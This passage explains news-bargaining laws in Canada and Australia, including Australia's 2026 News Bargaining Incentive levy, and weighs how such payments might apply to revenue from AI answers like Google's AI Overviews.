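Canada's Online News Act followed in 2023. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram that August to avoid paying. Google had threatened to remove Canadian news, but in November it agreed to pay C$100 million a year, about US$73 million. That is less than US$2 per Canadian, compared with about US$5 per Australian from both companies together.

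These laws brought publishers money, but they also showed that a platform can avoid paying by dropping news. Google's threat to do so may be more credible now, since it found no measurable loss of advertising revenue when it removed news from its services in a European experiment.

With AI answers, the effect of leaving would depend on what Google removed. If it stopped showing AI Overviews in a country that required payment, publishers would get many of their visits back. Google might not lose much at first, because people in Agarwal and Sen's experiment were about as satisfied without overviews and clicked about as many ads. Publishers would fare much worse if Google kept the overviews and removed only the sites it had to pay. A payment law would therefore need a rule, like the one in the UK order, that stops Google from punishing sites in its ordinary results.

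On August 20, 2026, Australia passed the News Bargaining Incentive, which applies to Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn whether or not they carry news. They must pay 2.5% of their Australian advertising revenue unless they reach deals with eight news businesses, according to Stan (2026), in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*.

AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive tweaks spark backlash* (2026) reports that under the version announced on August 3, deals worth 1.5% of that revenue would cancel the charge. A platform with A$1 billion in revenue could then save A$10 million by paying publishers A$15 million instead of paying the government A$25 million.

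The law doesn't cover AI platforms, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026), so OpenAI would owe nothing for ads in ChatGPT. Google's ads beside AI Overviews presumably count, because the levy applies to its digital advertising revenue in general. No country seems to have passed a law that sets publishers' share of the ad revenue from AI answers.

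If every country had charged Google 2.5% of its advertising revenue there, Google would have owed about $2.1 billion for the third quarter of 2026. By the lower of the earlier estimates, replacing the income that websites lose to AI Overviews would take about $2.4 billion a quarter. A levy like this avoids disputes over which ads belong to an AI answer and what each source contributed. But the Australian scheme pays only news businesses, so a recipe blog that lost most of its visitors to AI answers would get nothing.
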